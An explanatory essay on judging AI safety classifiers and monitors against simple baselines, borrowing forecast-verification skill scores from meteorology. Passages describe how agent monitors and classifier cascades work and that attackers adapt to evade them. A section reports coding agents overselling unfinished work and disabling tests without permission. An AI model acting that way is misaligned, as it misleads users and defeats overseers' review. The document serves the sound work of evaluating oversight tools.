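# Reporting the added value of AI safety classifiers relative to simple baselines

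## What safety classifiers do and what meteorologists mean by skill

A safety classifier reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations and returns a flag or a probability of harm. Developers run these classifiers, also called monitors, alongside their models and usually report how often a classifier is right or what share of the harmful cases it catches. A reader cannot tell from either figure alone how well a trivial rule would have done on the same cases. Weather forecasters met this problem in 1884 with John Finley's tornado forecasts, and they eventually addressed it with the skill score, which measures how much a forecast improves on a simple reference.

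Classifiers are only one layer of protection. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research group GovAI, lists five safeguard practices. Filtering the training data and post-training change the model itself. Monitoring and access control apply to the deployed service, and evaluations before release inform the other four practices.

### Kinds of safety classifier

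The most familiar kind of safety classifier filters text. OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard, the two examples in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), sort prompts and responses into fixed categories such as self-harm, hate speech and sexual content, and block or flag any that match. Some filters read only the prompt or only the response. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's filters for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic moved to an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt together with the response as the model produces it, because some responses look harmless without the prompt.

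An activation probe uses a language model's internal activations instead of text. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer of the model produces for every token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a prompt. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, which multiplies each token's activations by weights learned from labelled prompts, averages the results over the whole prompt, and converts the average to a number between 0 and 1. The probe requires almost no extra computation because the monitored model produces the activations anyway. Google DeepMind now uses probes in Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks.

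A third approach is to prompt a language model to do the classification. Kramár and colleagues gave a Gemini model a fixed detection prompt followed by the user's text, and parsed the answer. This needs no training, but running a second model of similar ability on every request can double the cost of the service. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, cut that cost by having Claude, Anthropic's model, assess each conversation right after responding, while the conversation is still in memory. On Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged, with a false positive rate of 1%.

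Agent monitors check the actions of AI systems that can run commands, edit files or send data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent. Routine actions, such as reading files, skip the check. A language model examines every other action before it runs, using only the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that a persuasive rationale cannot sway the result. In August 2026, the company made this monitor standard on most individual and team plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The monitor in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), by contrast, reads the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

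A single toolkit can combine several of these kinds. LlamaFirewall, one of the toolkits that *guardscope* (2026) surveys, detects jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), checks an agent's behaviour against its stated goal, and scans the code the agent writes.

### From a score to a consequence

Many classifiers produce a score, and a threshold turns the score into a flag. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), the guard model returns a probability, and ordinary application code decides what to allow or block. A lower threshold flags more of the harmful cases but also more of the harmless ones. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold according to the refusal rate they would tolerate, which in one experiment was 0.1% of the exchanges in WildChat, a collection of chat conversations. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" around the behaviour it wants to stop. It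 made this margin wider for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, which meant blocking more benign requests. A few systems have more than two outputs. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) proposes three for agents: execute the action, ask the user, or refuse.

The consequences of a flag vary even more. In recent Claude models, a flag can cause a refusal, either before the response begins or partway through it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can have the request sent automatically to another model instead. In other systems, a flag only prompts a further check. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a classifier that uses little compute reads everything and sends whatever it flags to a larger, more accurate one. In one version, the first classifier flagged about 10% of traffic, which would be intolerable if each flag meant a refusal.

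When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and escalates to the human. OpenAI's monitor can pause a task and ask the user to review it. The self-assessments of Zhang and colleagues include a priority score for human review. A false alarm may therefore deny a researcher an answer, take up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, or make an agent retry once.

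### Flags against the truth

This section uses an invented classifier, Monitor M, to define terms. Monitor M scores each session on a chat service and flags the session if its score passes a threshold. At that threshold, it flags 95% of harmful sessions and 1% of harmless ones. In deployment, 0.1% of the service's sessions are harmful, or 1,000 in a million. For a million sessions, the flags are distributed as follows.

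| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 hits | 9,990 false alarms | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 misses | 989,010 correct negatives | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The names in the cells are meteorologists' terms. The machine-learning equivalents are true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives. All but one of the usual measures can be calculated directly from these four counts.

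| Measure | Definition | Monitor M |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Harmful sessions as a share of all sessions | 0.1% |
| Recall | Hits as a share of harmful sessions | 95% |
| False positive rate | False alarms as a share of harmless sessions | 1% |
| Precision | Hits as a share of flags | 8.7% |
| Accuracy | Hits and correct negatives as a share of all sessions | 99.0% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.16 |
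| AUROC | Probability that a random harmful session scores higher than a random harmless one | 0.97 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either of the two is low. Unlike the other measures, AUROC doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. A value of 0.5 is chance. Only one threshold is known for Monitor M, so its AUROC of 0.97 is calculated using the flag itself as the score. A random harmful session scores higher than a random harmless one 94.05% of the time and ties with it 5.9% of the time, and counting each tie as half gives 0.97.

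Meteorologists call recall the hit rate or probability of detection. Their false alarm *rate* is the false positive rate, which is easy to confuse with the false alarm *ratio*, the share of flags that are wrong, or one minus precision. *Forecast verification*, an online guide by the Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, illustrates both with a made-up year of rain forecasts containing 38 false alarms. The rate is 15% (38 of 260 dry days), and the ratio is 32% (38 of 120 forecasts of rain).

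### Accuracy and skill

Anthropic tested its coding monitor on 10,000 real actions from its own staff and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The monitor blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and let through 17% of the overreaching ones. "Whether 17% is acceptable depends on what you're comparing against," the company wrote. The monitor is a large improvement for someone who would otherwise let the agent run with no checks, but arguably a step back for someone who reads every request carefully before approving it. In practice, though, Anthropic found that users approve 93% of the requests.

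Meteorologists distinguish accuracy from skill. *Forecast verification* defines accuracy as the level of agreement between forecast and truth, and skill as accuracy relative to some reference forecast. Accuracy in this sense is broader than the share of correct answers in the table above, since the mean squared error of a temperature forecast also measures it. Skill is useful because some weather is easy to forecast. A forecaster in a place where the weather changes little will make small errors without knowing much, and comparing the forecasts with a reference on the same days adjusts for this.

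The general formula, which the American Meteorological Society's glossary gives under *Skill*, works with just about any measure of accuracy:

**skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)**

The numerator is the forecast's gain over the reference, and the denominator is the gain a perfect forecast would make. A skill of 1 means a perfect forecast, 0 means no better than the reference, and a negative value means worse. The formula also works for error measures, where lower is better, because the numerator and denominator both change sign.

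EUMeTrain's *Skill Scores*, a lesson from a European training project for forecasters, describes the reference as a forecast that usually takes no effort or knowledge to prepare. The two most common references are climatology and persistence, according to the National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics*.

Climatology forecasts what usually happens. For tomorrow's temperature in a town, it gives the long-term average for the date, regardless of today's weather. The US Climate Prediction Center's *Skill Score Explanation* uses a 30-year average. The equivalent baseline for a safety classifier gives every session the base rate as its probability of harm, without reading the session. On Monitor M's service, that probability is 0.1%. If the operator knows the rate for a subgroup, such as one product or account type, climatology can use that rate instead.

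A persistence forecast assumes no change, so it predicts that tomorrow will be as warm as today. A persistence rule for a chat service would give each new session the last known label from the same account. If reviewers found the account's previous session harmful, the rule would flag the new one. Otherwise, it would let the new session pass. The rule uses the account's history but ignores the content of the new session.

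*Forecast verification* includes a sample of ten daily temperature forecasts that can be scored against both climatology and persistence, with an assumed climatological temperature of 14 °C. From the second day to the tenth (persistence needs a day before it), the forecasts have a mean squared error of 7.1, compared with 31.4 for forecasting 14 °C every day and 27.7 for repeating the previous day's temperature. With a perfect score of 0, the skill is (7.1 − 31.4) / (0 − 31.4), or 0.77, against climatology, and 0.74 against persistence. The choice of reference makes little difference in this sample but can make a large one on other data, so a skill figure needs the name of its reference next to it.

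### How far the weather analogy goes

Meteorological methods for measuring skill can apply to safety classifiers, even though classifiers mostly judge existing content rather than predict future events. *Forecast verification* offers its methods for estimates as well as forecasts, and for fields beyond weather. *Skill*, an older entry in the Glossary of Meteorology, covers the effectiveness of detection techniques as well as the accuracy of forecasts.

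In other respects, safety classifiers closely resemble tornado forecasts. Tornadoes are rare, and serious misuse is rare on most services. Both kinds of system make the same sort of judgement repeatedly, which allows statistics to accumulate. False alarms cause harm in both fields but are sometimes accepted on purpose. *Forecast verification* gives the example of fog at airports, where a miss is so serious that forecasters may be justified in predicting fog too often. Anthropic's wide safety margin follows the same reasoning, and it has inconvenienced users. In June 2026, asking "What is protein?" moved one user from Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic soon fixed that case.

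The analogy with weather forecasting is weaker where people are involved, because attackers can adapt to a classifier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophisticated attackers continuously test the company's safeguards and try to get around them, and Kramár and colleagues concede that their improvements to probes do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. A skill score measured on past traffic may therefore go out of date faster than a score for rain forecasts. The classifier can also change the base rate, because attackers who are repeatedly refused may rephrase their requests or move to another service.

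The other weak point is the ground truth used to score the classifier. Rain gauges have errors, but meteorologists can usually ignore them because forecast errors are much larger. No comparable instrument measures harm. Zhang and colleagues measured their 78% against the verdicts of a stronger classifier, which can itself be wrong. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models and found that MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard gave similar verdicts while Llama Guard's differed; developers had trained the guards on different lists of harms. Some of these lists also depend on company policy. For example, one category of refusal in Claude models covers help with building competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. If Anthropic dropped that restriction, those requests would count as harmless and every flag on them would become a false alarm, even though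 the classifier and the traffic were the same.

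## Why accuracy, F1 and detection rates mislead when harm is rare

### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps forecast whether conditions would be favourable or unfavourable to tornadoes in 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. He scored "favourable" as a forecast of "tornado" and "unfavourable" as "no tornado". Murphy (1996) pooled the results in *The Finley Affair*.

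| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's measure was the percentage of correct forecasts, which comes to 96.6% over the three months. Within six months, three critics had replied.

The first was the geologist G. K. Gilbert, who pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado", which requires no study of the weather, would have been right 98.2% of the time. Finley made 95 errors, while this rule would have made 51, one for each tornado. Finley's skill relative to the rule is therefore 1 − 95/51, or −0.86.

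Gilbert proposed two other measures. The first, now called the critical success index, divides the hits by the number of occasions when Finley forecast a tornado or one occurred, which gives 28/123, or 0.23. It leaves out the 2,680 correct negatives, so easy forecasts on quiet days cannot inflate it. The second, now called the Gilbert skill score, also removes the hits expected by chance. If Finley had scattered his 100 tornado forecasts at random, about 1.8 would have coincided with a tornado (100 × 51/2,803). Subtracting 1.8 from both the numerator and the denominator gives 0.22.

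In November 1884, the philosopher C. S. Peirce instead subtracted the false alarm rate from the hit rate. He imagined a forecaster who is infallible on some fraction of occasions and guesses on the rest. The forecaster guesses "tornado" equally often whether or not one is coming, so the guesses add the same amount to both rates. Subtraction cancels the guesses and leaves the infallible fraction. For Finley, this is 28/51 − 72/2,752, or 0.52.

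M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, published two more measures. The first, from 1885, is the square of the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, and Finley's forecasts score 0.14. The second, from 1888, corrects Finley's percentage of correct forecasts for chance. A forecaster who said "tornado" 100 times at random would get 2,655.6 forecasts right on average, and Finley got 2,708 of his 2,803 right. His skill is (2,708 − 2,655.6)/(2,803 − 2,655.6), or 0.36. This measure is now called the Heidke skill score, after a meteorologist who proposed it again in 1926. Doolittle thought single percentages that mixed tornado forecasts with no-tornado forecasts were worthless to begin with, and that removing chance "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

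### Why the scores disagree

Finley's table thus gives a skill of −0.86 against "never", 0.36 on the Heidke score and 0.52 on the Peirce score.

The −0.86 and the 0.36 differ only in the reference against which they compare Finley's accuracy of 96.6%. The −0.86 uses never forecasting a tornado, which is right 98.2% of the time, and the 0.36 uses the Heidke score's random forecaster, which is right 94.7% of the time. The random forecaster is easier to beat because it must forecast tornadoes as often as Finley did, about twice as often as they occurred, and nearly all of its tornado forecasts are wrong.

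The Peirce score also changes the weights. It equals 1 − 23/51 − 72/2,752, so each miss subtracts 1/51 of a point and each false alarm subtracts 1/2,752. One missed tornado therefore counts as much as about 54 false alarms. With these weights, always forecasting a tornado and never forecasting one both score exactly 0. The 54-to-1 ratio comes entirely from how rare tornadoes are. It doesn't account for the damage they do or the harm from a needless warning, which the later section on unequal costs covers.

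Skill against "never" simplifies to (hits − false alarms)/events, here (28 − 72)/51. A forecaster therefore beats "never" on accuracy only if precision exceeds 50%, meaning that more than half of the positive forecasts are right. Useful warnings of rare dangers often have lower precision, so forecasts that lose to "never" on accuracy can still be useful.

Finley's tornado forecasts still held a good deal of information. In 1893 the German climatologist Wladimir Köppen showed that a tornado occurred after 28% of the "tornado" forecasts and 0.9% of the "no tornado" forecasts, compared with 1.8% overall. That difference would have been useful to someone with a storm cellar nearby. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather and climate research centre, correctly gives an odds ratio of about 45 but misinterprets it as 45-to-1 odds that a tornado forecast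 would be a hit. Those odds were only 28 to 72, which is about 45 times the odds of a tornado after a "no tornado" forecast.

### The same scores in machine learning

Researchers in other fields arrived at most of these scores independently, so a paper on safety classifiers may use one of them under another name. The Heidke score is Cohen's kappa, which is familiar in machine learning as a measure of agreement between two annotators. *Appendix C Verification Measures*, from the manual of the forecast verification package MET, lists the two names as synonyms. The Peirce score equals recall minus the false positive rate, and medical researchers call it Youden's J. The critical success index is the Jaccard index of the flagged cases and the harmful ones, which is the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union.

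F1 is a fixed function of the Jaccard index: F1 = 2 × Jaccard / (1 + Jaccard). The two therefore always rank classifiers in the same order on the same data, and F1 is always higher except at 0 and 1, where they are equal. Doolittle's 1885 measure is the square of the Matthews correlation coefficient.

The table below applies the scores to Finley and to Monitor M at its deployed base rate of 0.1%.

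| Meteorological name | Machine-learning name | Finley | Monitor M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction correct | Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.990 |
| Skill against "never" | (no common name) | −0.86 | −9.04 |
| Critical success index | Jaccard index | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| (no common name) | F1 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Gilbert skill score | (no common name) | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Heidke skill score | Cohen's kappa | 0.36 | 0.16 |
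| Peirce skill score | Youden's J | 0.52 | 0.94 |

Monitor M, at 99.0% accuracy, is less accurate than a rule that never flags anything, which scores 99.9%. The monitor makes 10,040 errors per million sessions, about ten times as many as that rule.

Monitor M does far better than Finley on the Peirce score but far worse on the Heidke score, the critical success index and F1, mainly because harm on its service is 18 times rarer than tornadoes were in Finley's districts. *An extension of WeatherBench 2 to binary hydroclimatic forecasts* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 scores for yes-or-no forecasts by whether they depend on the base rate. Accuracy, precision, the critical success index and the Gilbert and Heidke scores depend on it, while recall, the false positive rate, the Peirce score and AUROC do not. If two papers report kappa or F1 on test sets with different shares of harmful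 cases, the gap between their results is partly due to the test sets.

The Peirce score does not depend on the base rate, but when events are very rare it is nearly the same as recall, as CAWCR notes, and it hardly responds to false alarms. Suppose an update to Monitor M doubled its false positive rate to 2%. Reviewers would face 19,980 false alarms per million sessions instead of 9,990, yet the Peirce score would fall only from 0.94 to 0.93. The Heidke score would fall by nearly half, from 0.16 to 0.08. The Heidke score is therefore more useful to a developer who is choosing between two versions of a monitor on the same traffic and wants to know how the review queue has changed, while the Peirce score is better for comparing results across services.

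### Precision at different base rates

Precision depends on the base rate in a way that is easy to calculate. With a base rate π, recall H and false positive rate F:

**precision = Hπ / (Hπ + F(1 − π))**

The calculation is simpler in odds. A flag multiplies the odds of harm by H/F, which for Monitor M is 0.95/0.01, or 95. On a test set that is half harmful, a flag raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 95 to 1, a precision of 99%. At a base rate of 1%, the odds rise from 1 to 99 to 95 to 99, and precision is 49%. At the deployed rate of 0.1%, they rise from 1 to 999 to 95 to 999, and precision is 8.7%. The classifier is the same in all three cases, but the share of its flags that are wrong rises from about 1% on the balanced test set to about 91% in deployment.

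Monitor M would beat "never" on accuracy only if its precision were above 50%. By the same arithmetic, that requires starting odds of more than 1 to 95, which is a base rate above about 1.04%.

These figures are accurate only if recall and the false positive rate stay constant when the base rate changes, which may not happen in practice. A benchmark's harmless cases may be easier to recognise than those in real traffic, and its harmful cases may be more blatant. Reweighting for the base rate corrects the proportions of harmful and harmless cases but not these differences in difficulty.

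### How rare harm is in practice

Published rates of harm vary widely, and some describe a dataset more than the traffic it came from. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard 3 on prompts in the Chinese used in Taiwan. Of the 18,134 prompts in their data, 7.18% are unsafe. They say this rate reflects the natural distribution in real conversations and compare it to ToxicChat, an earlier dataset of chat prompts.

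The rate of unsafe prompts in actual chats is probably much lower than 7.18%, judging by how the researchers assembled the data. Of the 1,302 unsafe prompts, 621 are titles of posts on a Taiwanese bulletin board. Another 633 are safe prompts that an uncensored language model rewrote as unsafe ones, with people checking the results. Only 48 came from real conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot data had 21,012 distinct prompts, from which automated filters picked 930 for people to label. The 48 unsafe prompts are 0.23% of the distinct prompts, about a thirtieth of the 7.18% rate. The true figure could be higher, since the filters may have missed some unsafe prompts, but the 7.18% still depends on how the researchers combined their sources.

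Misbehaviour by coding agents seems to be more common than that. In SWE-chat, a public dataset of real coding-agent sessions, a language-model judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. Overselling meant leading the user to believe the work was more complete or better tested than the agent's records supported, and a case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. The judge also found severe evasion of monitoring or review, such as disabling tests without permission, in 1.9% of sessions. Almost half of the evasion cases came from one user, whose project had unusually explicit review rules that agents could break. An average rate can therefore be a poor guide to a particular user's sessions.

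A judge is also a classifier, and its false positives inflate the rate it reports. If a judge had Monitor M's error rates, it would flag 1% of sessions even in a dataset with no misbehaviour. A reported rate of 1.8% would then correspond to a true rate of (1.8% − 1%)/(95% − 1%), or about 0.9%. Checking for false positives matters more when the true rate is lower. SWE-chat did this by having a second model argue against each severe finding.

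### Floors for recall and F1

The trivial baseline of flagging everything catches 100% of harmful cases, so a detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. Some methods guarantee perfect recall on known cases. For example, *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on formal guarantees for guardrail classifiers, describes a "pessimistic" threshold equal to the lowest score of any known harmful case. This threshold catches every known harmful case, however poor the classifier, so the classifier's quality shows only in how many harmless cases it also flags.

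F1 is supposed to prevent this kind of gaming by including precision, but it does so only partly. Take a rule that flags a random share p of all cases. Its precision is the base rate π, its recall is p, and its F1 is 2πp/(π + p). That expression rises steadily with p, so the best strategy for a rule that knows nothing is to flag everything, with an F1 of:

**F1 of "flag everything" = 2π / (1 + π)**

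*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves the same result for any classifier that gives every case the same score. On a balanced benchmark, the formula gives an F1 of 0.67. *Beyond Red-Teaming* evaluates its classifiers on 100 harmful and 100 harmless records from the ToxiGen dataset, so blocking every message would score 0.67 on that set.

Papers that report a baseline for F1 sometimes choose one that scores lower than flagging every case. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies the moral values expressed in texts, compares its models with a random classifier that flags cases at the base rate, π. The random classifier's F1 is also π, or 0.5 on balanced data. A model with an F1 of 0.6 on a balanced benchmark would beat this baseline, even though flagging every case would score about 0.67.

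The table gives Monitor M's results at several base rates, with the trivial value next to each.

| Base rate | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of "never flag" | F1 | F1 of "flag everything" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (balanced benchmark) | 99% | 97.0% | 50.0% | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| 20% (TWGuard's test set) | 96% | 98.2% | 80.0% | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 7.2% (TWGuard's full dataset) | 88% | 98.7% | 92.8% | 0.91 | 0.13 |
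| 1.8% (severe overselling in SWE-chat) | 64% | 98.9% | 98.2% | 0.76 | 0.04 |
| 0.23% (unsafe prompts found in the Taiwanese chats) | 18% | 99.0% | 99.8% | 0.30 | 0.005 |
| 0.1% (Monitor M's service) | 8.7% | 99.0% | 99.9% | 0.16 | 0.002 |

As harm becomes rarer, accuracy rises slightly while precision falls sharply. "Never flag" becomes very hard to beat on accuracy because it is almost always right, while the F1 of "flag everything" falls toward zero and becomes very easy to beat. At 0.1% prevalence, Monitor M's F1 of 0.16 is about 80 times that of "flag everything", although most people would consider 0.16 a poor score.

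An F1 figure is therefore hard to interpret without the share of harmful cases in the test set. Chu and colleagues report an F1 of 0.965 for TWGuard and 0.676 for the original Llama Guard 3, on a test set that is 20% unsafe. Flagging everything in that set would score 0.333. On a balanced set it would score 0.667, and an F1 of 0.676 would be only 0.01 higher. The general skill formula can make such results comparable. With "flag everything" as the reference, TWGuard's skill is (0.965 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333), or 0.95, and Llama Guard's is 0.51. Kappa and Youden's J need no such adjustment, because flagging everything scores 0 on both.

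A more basic objection to F1 is that, of the 32 measures assessed in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), it was the only one that had neither of two desirable properties. One of these properties is that correct probabilities should get the best expected score (see the section on probability scores).

### AUROC and precision-recall curves

AUROC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, and the area under it can be estimated as "average precision". The chance baseline for AUROC is always 0.5, but for the area under the precision-recall curve it equals the base rate.

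For years the standard advice has been to prefer precision-recall curves when positive cases are rare. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) make the case with two imaginary sets of 20 data points, one with 10 positives and 10 negatives, the other with 5 positives and 15 negatives. A classifier has a recall of 0.6, a false positive rate of 0.4 and an accuracy of 0.6 on both sets. Only its precision changes, falling from 0.6 to 0.33, which means that most of its positive calls on the second set are wrong. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide for image analysis, likewise warns that AUROC neglects precision when classes are imbalanced. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the false positive rate divides by all the negatives, so a great many false positives can still produce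 a small rate. Monitor M, for example, has a false positive rate of 1% but raises 9,990 false alarms.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that this confuses the classifier's performance with the dataset's class balance. They simulated three classifiers of different quality on 10,000 cases, with one positive for every 1, 9 or 99 negatives. Each classifier's AUROC stayed the same at all three ratios, but the area under its precision-recall curve changed drastically. Subtracting the baseline, dividing by it or rescaling did not remove the effect of imbalance. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of detecting a rare heart condition, accepts that average precision is not comparable across datasets with different base rates. It still selects its models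 by average precision, because that is more sensitive to errors at the top of the ranking, where a screening tool operates, and it also reports AUROC.

AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve differ in how they weight errors near the top of the ranking, according to McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*. They prove that AUROC is one minus the average false positive rate, taken at thresholds set by the scores of the positive cases. The precision-recall area has nearly the same formula, but it divides each false positive rate by the share of all cases that score above the threshold. Few cases score above a high threshold, so errors there count the most. If a developer swaps a harmful case with the harmless one ranked just above it, AUROC rises by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but the precision-recall area rises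 more near the top.

McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve depends on how people will use the scores, not on imbalance itself. They recommend AUROC when the use is unknown or when misses are the main concern, and the precision-recall area when false positives are a serious problem and only the highest-scored items matter. They searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 claiming that the precision-recall area is better under imbalance. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that did not make the claim.

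They also found a fairness problem with the precision-recall area. They simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%. Repeatedly choosing changes that raised the overall precision-recall area favoured the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation, AUROC for the 1% group fell. The effect was weaker and more mixed on real datasets, where the groups' base rates differed less. A developer who tunes a safety classifier this way on pooled traffic could improve it for the product with the most misuse at the expense of the others.

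Safety classifiers that block requests usually operate at the far left of the ROC curve, where false positives are rare, as with the 0.1% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed. AUROC is weak evidence of how well a classifier performs in that region. If 1,000 of a million sessions are harmful, a classifier could rank 999 harmless sessions as most likely to be harmful, then all the harmful ones, then the rest, and still have an AUROC of 0.999. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless sessions, it might catch no harmful ones. Its average precision is about 0.31, which reveals the problem, but only because the test data has the same base rate as deployment. On a balanced test set, the same classifier would have an average precision of 0.99.

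Recall at a fixed, low false positive rate reveals the fault on either test set. Richardson and colleagues recommend a similar metric, partial AUROC over only low false positive rates, which does not change with the base rate. They also point out that anyone can calculate precision from a point on the ROC curve and a base rate. In one of their simulations, precision at the same point is 0.87 with 9 negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99.

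Chu and colleagues report a recall of 0.940 and a false positive rate of 0.002 for TWGuard. Its precision on the test set was 99%, but at the 0.23% rate of unsafe prompts found in the Taiwanese chats, the same error rates imply a precision of about 52%. For the original Llama Guard, with a recall of 0.564 and a false positive rate of 0.026, precision would fall from 84% to about 5%.

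## Choosing the reference

The simple references "never flag" and "flag everything" ignore what the operator usually knows before reading a session, such as which product it came from or whether reviewers found harm in the same account last week. A rule that uses this knowledge is harder to beat, so a classifier may add a lot over the simple references but almost nothing over that rule.

*Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference* (Murphy, 1992) gives the usual principle of choosing the most accurate naive forecasting method as the reference. Meteorologists had known for more than 30 years when climatology is more accurate than persistence, and that a weighted average of the two is more accurate than either. Murphy was surprised that this knowledge had hardly affected their practice. Many official forecasts would have had lower skill scores if the weighted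 average had been the reference.

### Climatology, persistence and a blend

Suppose a share π of an account's sessions are harmful, and the labels of consecutive sessions (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) have correlation r. Suppose also that the series is stationary, meaning that π and r do not change over time. Each label then has variance π(1 − π).

A blended forecast gives a weight w to the last label and 1 − w to the base rate. Its error is (next label − π) − w(last label − π). Squaring this and taking the average gives the expected Brier score, for which lower is better:

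**π(1 − π)(1 − 2wr + w²)**

Setting w = 0 gives climatology, and w = 1 gives persistence. The best blend, with the lowest Brier score, is at w = r. The table compares the scores of all three, for a base rate of 2% and a correlation of r = 0.6, with that of a monitor that scores 0.0120 on the same traffic.

| Reference | Expected Brier score | With π = 0.02 and r = 0.6 | Skill of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
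| Climatology | π(1 − π) | 0.0196 | 0.39 |
| Persistence | 2π(1 − π)(1 − r) | 0.0157 | 0.23 |
| Best blend | π(1 − π)(1 − r²) | 0.0125 | 0.04 |

The monitor has a skill of 0.39 against climatology, but the blend has a skill of r², or 0.36, without using the content of any session. The account's last label is therefore enough to get nearly all of the monitor's gain over the base rate.

Persistence beats climatology only if 2(1 − r) < 1, or r > 0.5. The blend beats both for any r between 0 and 1. Its advantage over the better of the two is largest at r = 0.5, where they tie and the blend's score is 25% lower than theirs.

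For yes/no labels, r is the chance of harm after a harmful session minus the chance after a harmless one. The blend forecasts exactly these two chances, here 60.8% and 0.8%. Persistence forecasts 100% and 0%, and squared error penalizes that overconfidence heavily.

A reader who knows r can convert a published skill score from one reference to another. The monitor's score is 0.612 times climatology's, and the blend's is 0.64 times climatology's. The monitor's score is therefore 0.612/0.64 = 0.956 times the blend's, so its skill against the blend is 1 − 0.956, or about 0.04.

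An even weaker reference would give every session a 50% chance of harm. Its Brier score is always 0.25, and against it the same monitor has a skill of 0.95. *Forecast verification* says that random chance is usually not the best comparison in meteorology, and suggests climatology or persistence instead. Machine-learning papers often use chance because it corresponds to a kappa of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

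### The best yes/no reference

A classifier that only flags or passes a session needs a reference that does the same. Briggs and Ruppert, in *Assessing the Skill of Yes/No Forecasts for Markov Observations*, derive the best yes/no reference for series in which the chance of an event depends on the previous outcome. It forecasts "yes" whenever that chance exceeds a threshold, which depends on how serious false alarms are relative to misses. If the two errors are equally serious, the threshold is 50%.

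One test used 321 rain forecasts for Oklahoma City, made one day ahead. Rain fell after 27% of wet days and 19% of dry days. Both figures are below 50%, so the best naive forecast was always "dry" when false alarms and missed rain count equally. It was right 79% of the time. Persistence was right only about 70% of the time, because it forecast rain after every wet day. One media forecaster, right about 84% of the time, had a skill of 0.25 against "always dry" but about 0.47 against persistence. The forecaster therefore looked better against persistence, even though persistence uses more information than "always dry".

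Safety classifiers for rare harms are often in the same position. On Monitor M's service, harm could be 400 times as likely as usual after a harmful session, and the chance would still be only 40%. If missed harms and false alarms counted equally, the best yes/no reference would still be "never flag". If missed harms counted for more, the threshold for flagging would be lower, which might justify flagging every account with a recent harmful session.

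### A zero-skill line fixed in advance

The US National Hurricane Center measures the skill of its forecasts against a blend of climatology and persistence. For a storm's track, the reference is CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses the date and the storm's position, wind speed and recent changes, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) treats CLIPER5's errors as the "no-skill" level. In 2025, the centre's 48-hour Atlantic track forecasts were off by 53.4 nautical miles on average, compared with 190.6 for CLIPER5, which is a skill of 72%.

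CLIPER began as a forecasting tool. *The National Hurricane Center Tropical Cyclone Model Guidance Suite* (DeMaria, Franklin and colleagues, 2022) reports that forecasters relied on it less by the 1980s as better models arrived, but the centre kept it as a benchmark. A company could likewise keep running a retired safety filter as a benchmark for its replacements.

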